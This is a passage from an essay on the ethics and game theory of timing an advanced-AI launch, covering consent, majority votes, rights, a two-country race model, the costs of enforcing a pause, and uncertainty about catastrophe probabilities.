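In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom's paper, he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population rather than everyone's individual consent, since giving each person a veto would block almost any large project. He finds it shocking that Bostrom never mentions consent. This is a strong objection to the surgery comparison, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission and does not endanger everyone else in the hospital.

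A vote would not settle every moral question, though. Bostrom observes that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch, while the young and comfortable lose less by waiting. A healthy majority could therefore vote for a delay during which a sick minority would die. A vote for an early launch could also be wrong if, as many people think, rights limit what anyone may do to increase the total benefit. A doctor may not kill one healthy person to save five patients who need organs, and an AI company might likewise have no right to endanger healthy people to cure others.

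### Rivals and unknown numbers

The model also assumes a single decision-maker. Suppose two countries can each race or wait, and the risk falls from 20% to 10% only if both wait. With the numbers in the table's first row, each country then gains 10 from the lower risk and loses 2 by waiting, for a net gain of 8. A country that waits alone loses 2 and is no safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a more formal race model in which both rivals suffer equally from a catastrophe. The risk therefore cancels out of their decisions about when to deploy, and even an enormous danger does not deter them.

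That result depends on what the rivals believe about each other. If being ahead is worth less than 8 to each country in the example, both would prefer to wait, provided each could verify that the other was waiting. If it is worth more, they face a prisoner's dilemma and would also need penalties for cheating. Häggström thinks China's leaders are unlikely to be more eager than American leaders to destroy the world, and that people who cite China as a reason to race overlook this.

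Enforcing a pause would do harm besides the loss of medical advances. On a panel in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in training frontier models, and the entrepreneur Max Hodak answered that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Anyone who agrees with Hodak should use a much larger C, but nobody knows how to measure lost freedom in the same units as lost lives.

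The probabilities are hardly more certain. One response is to average over them. Someone who finds the first and third rows of the table equally plausible should expect a gain of 5.25, so delay is the better choice, even though haste is better in one of the two cases. But the equal weights are a guess, and Häggström's estimate of a double-digit risk is open to the same doubt he raises about everyone else's. If no one can defend a number, the decision may depend on who bears the burden of proof. Häggström places it on the developers, while Barnett starts from a "presumption of liberty" and places it on those who would stop them.
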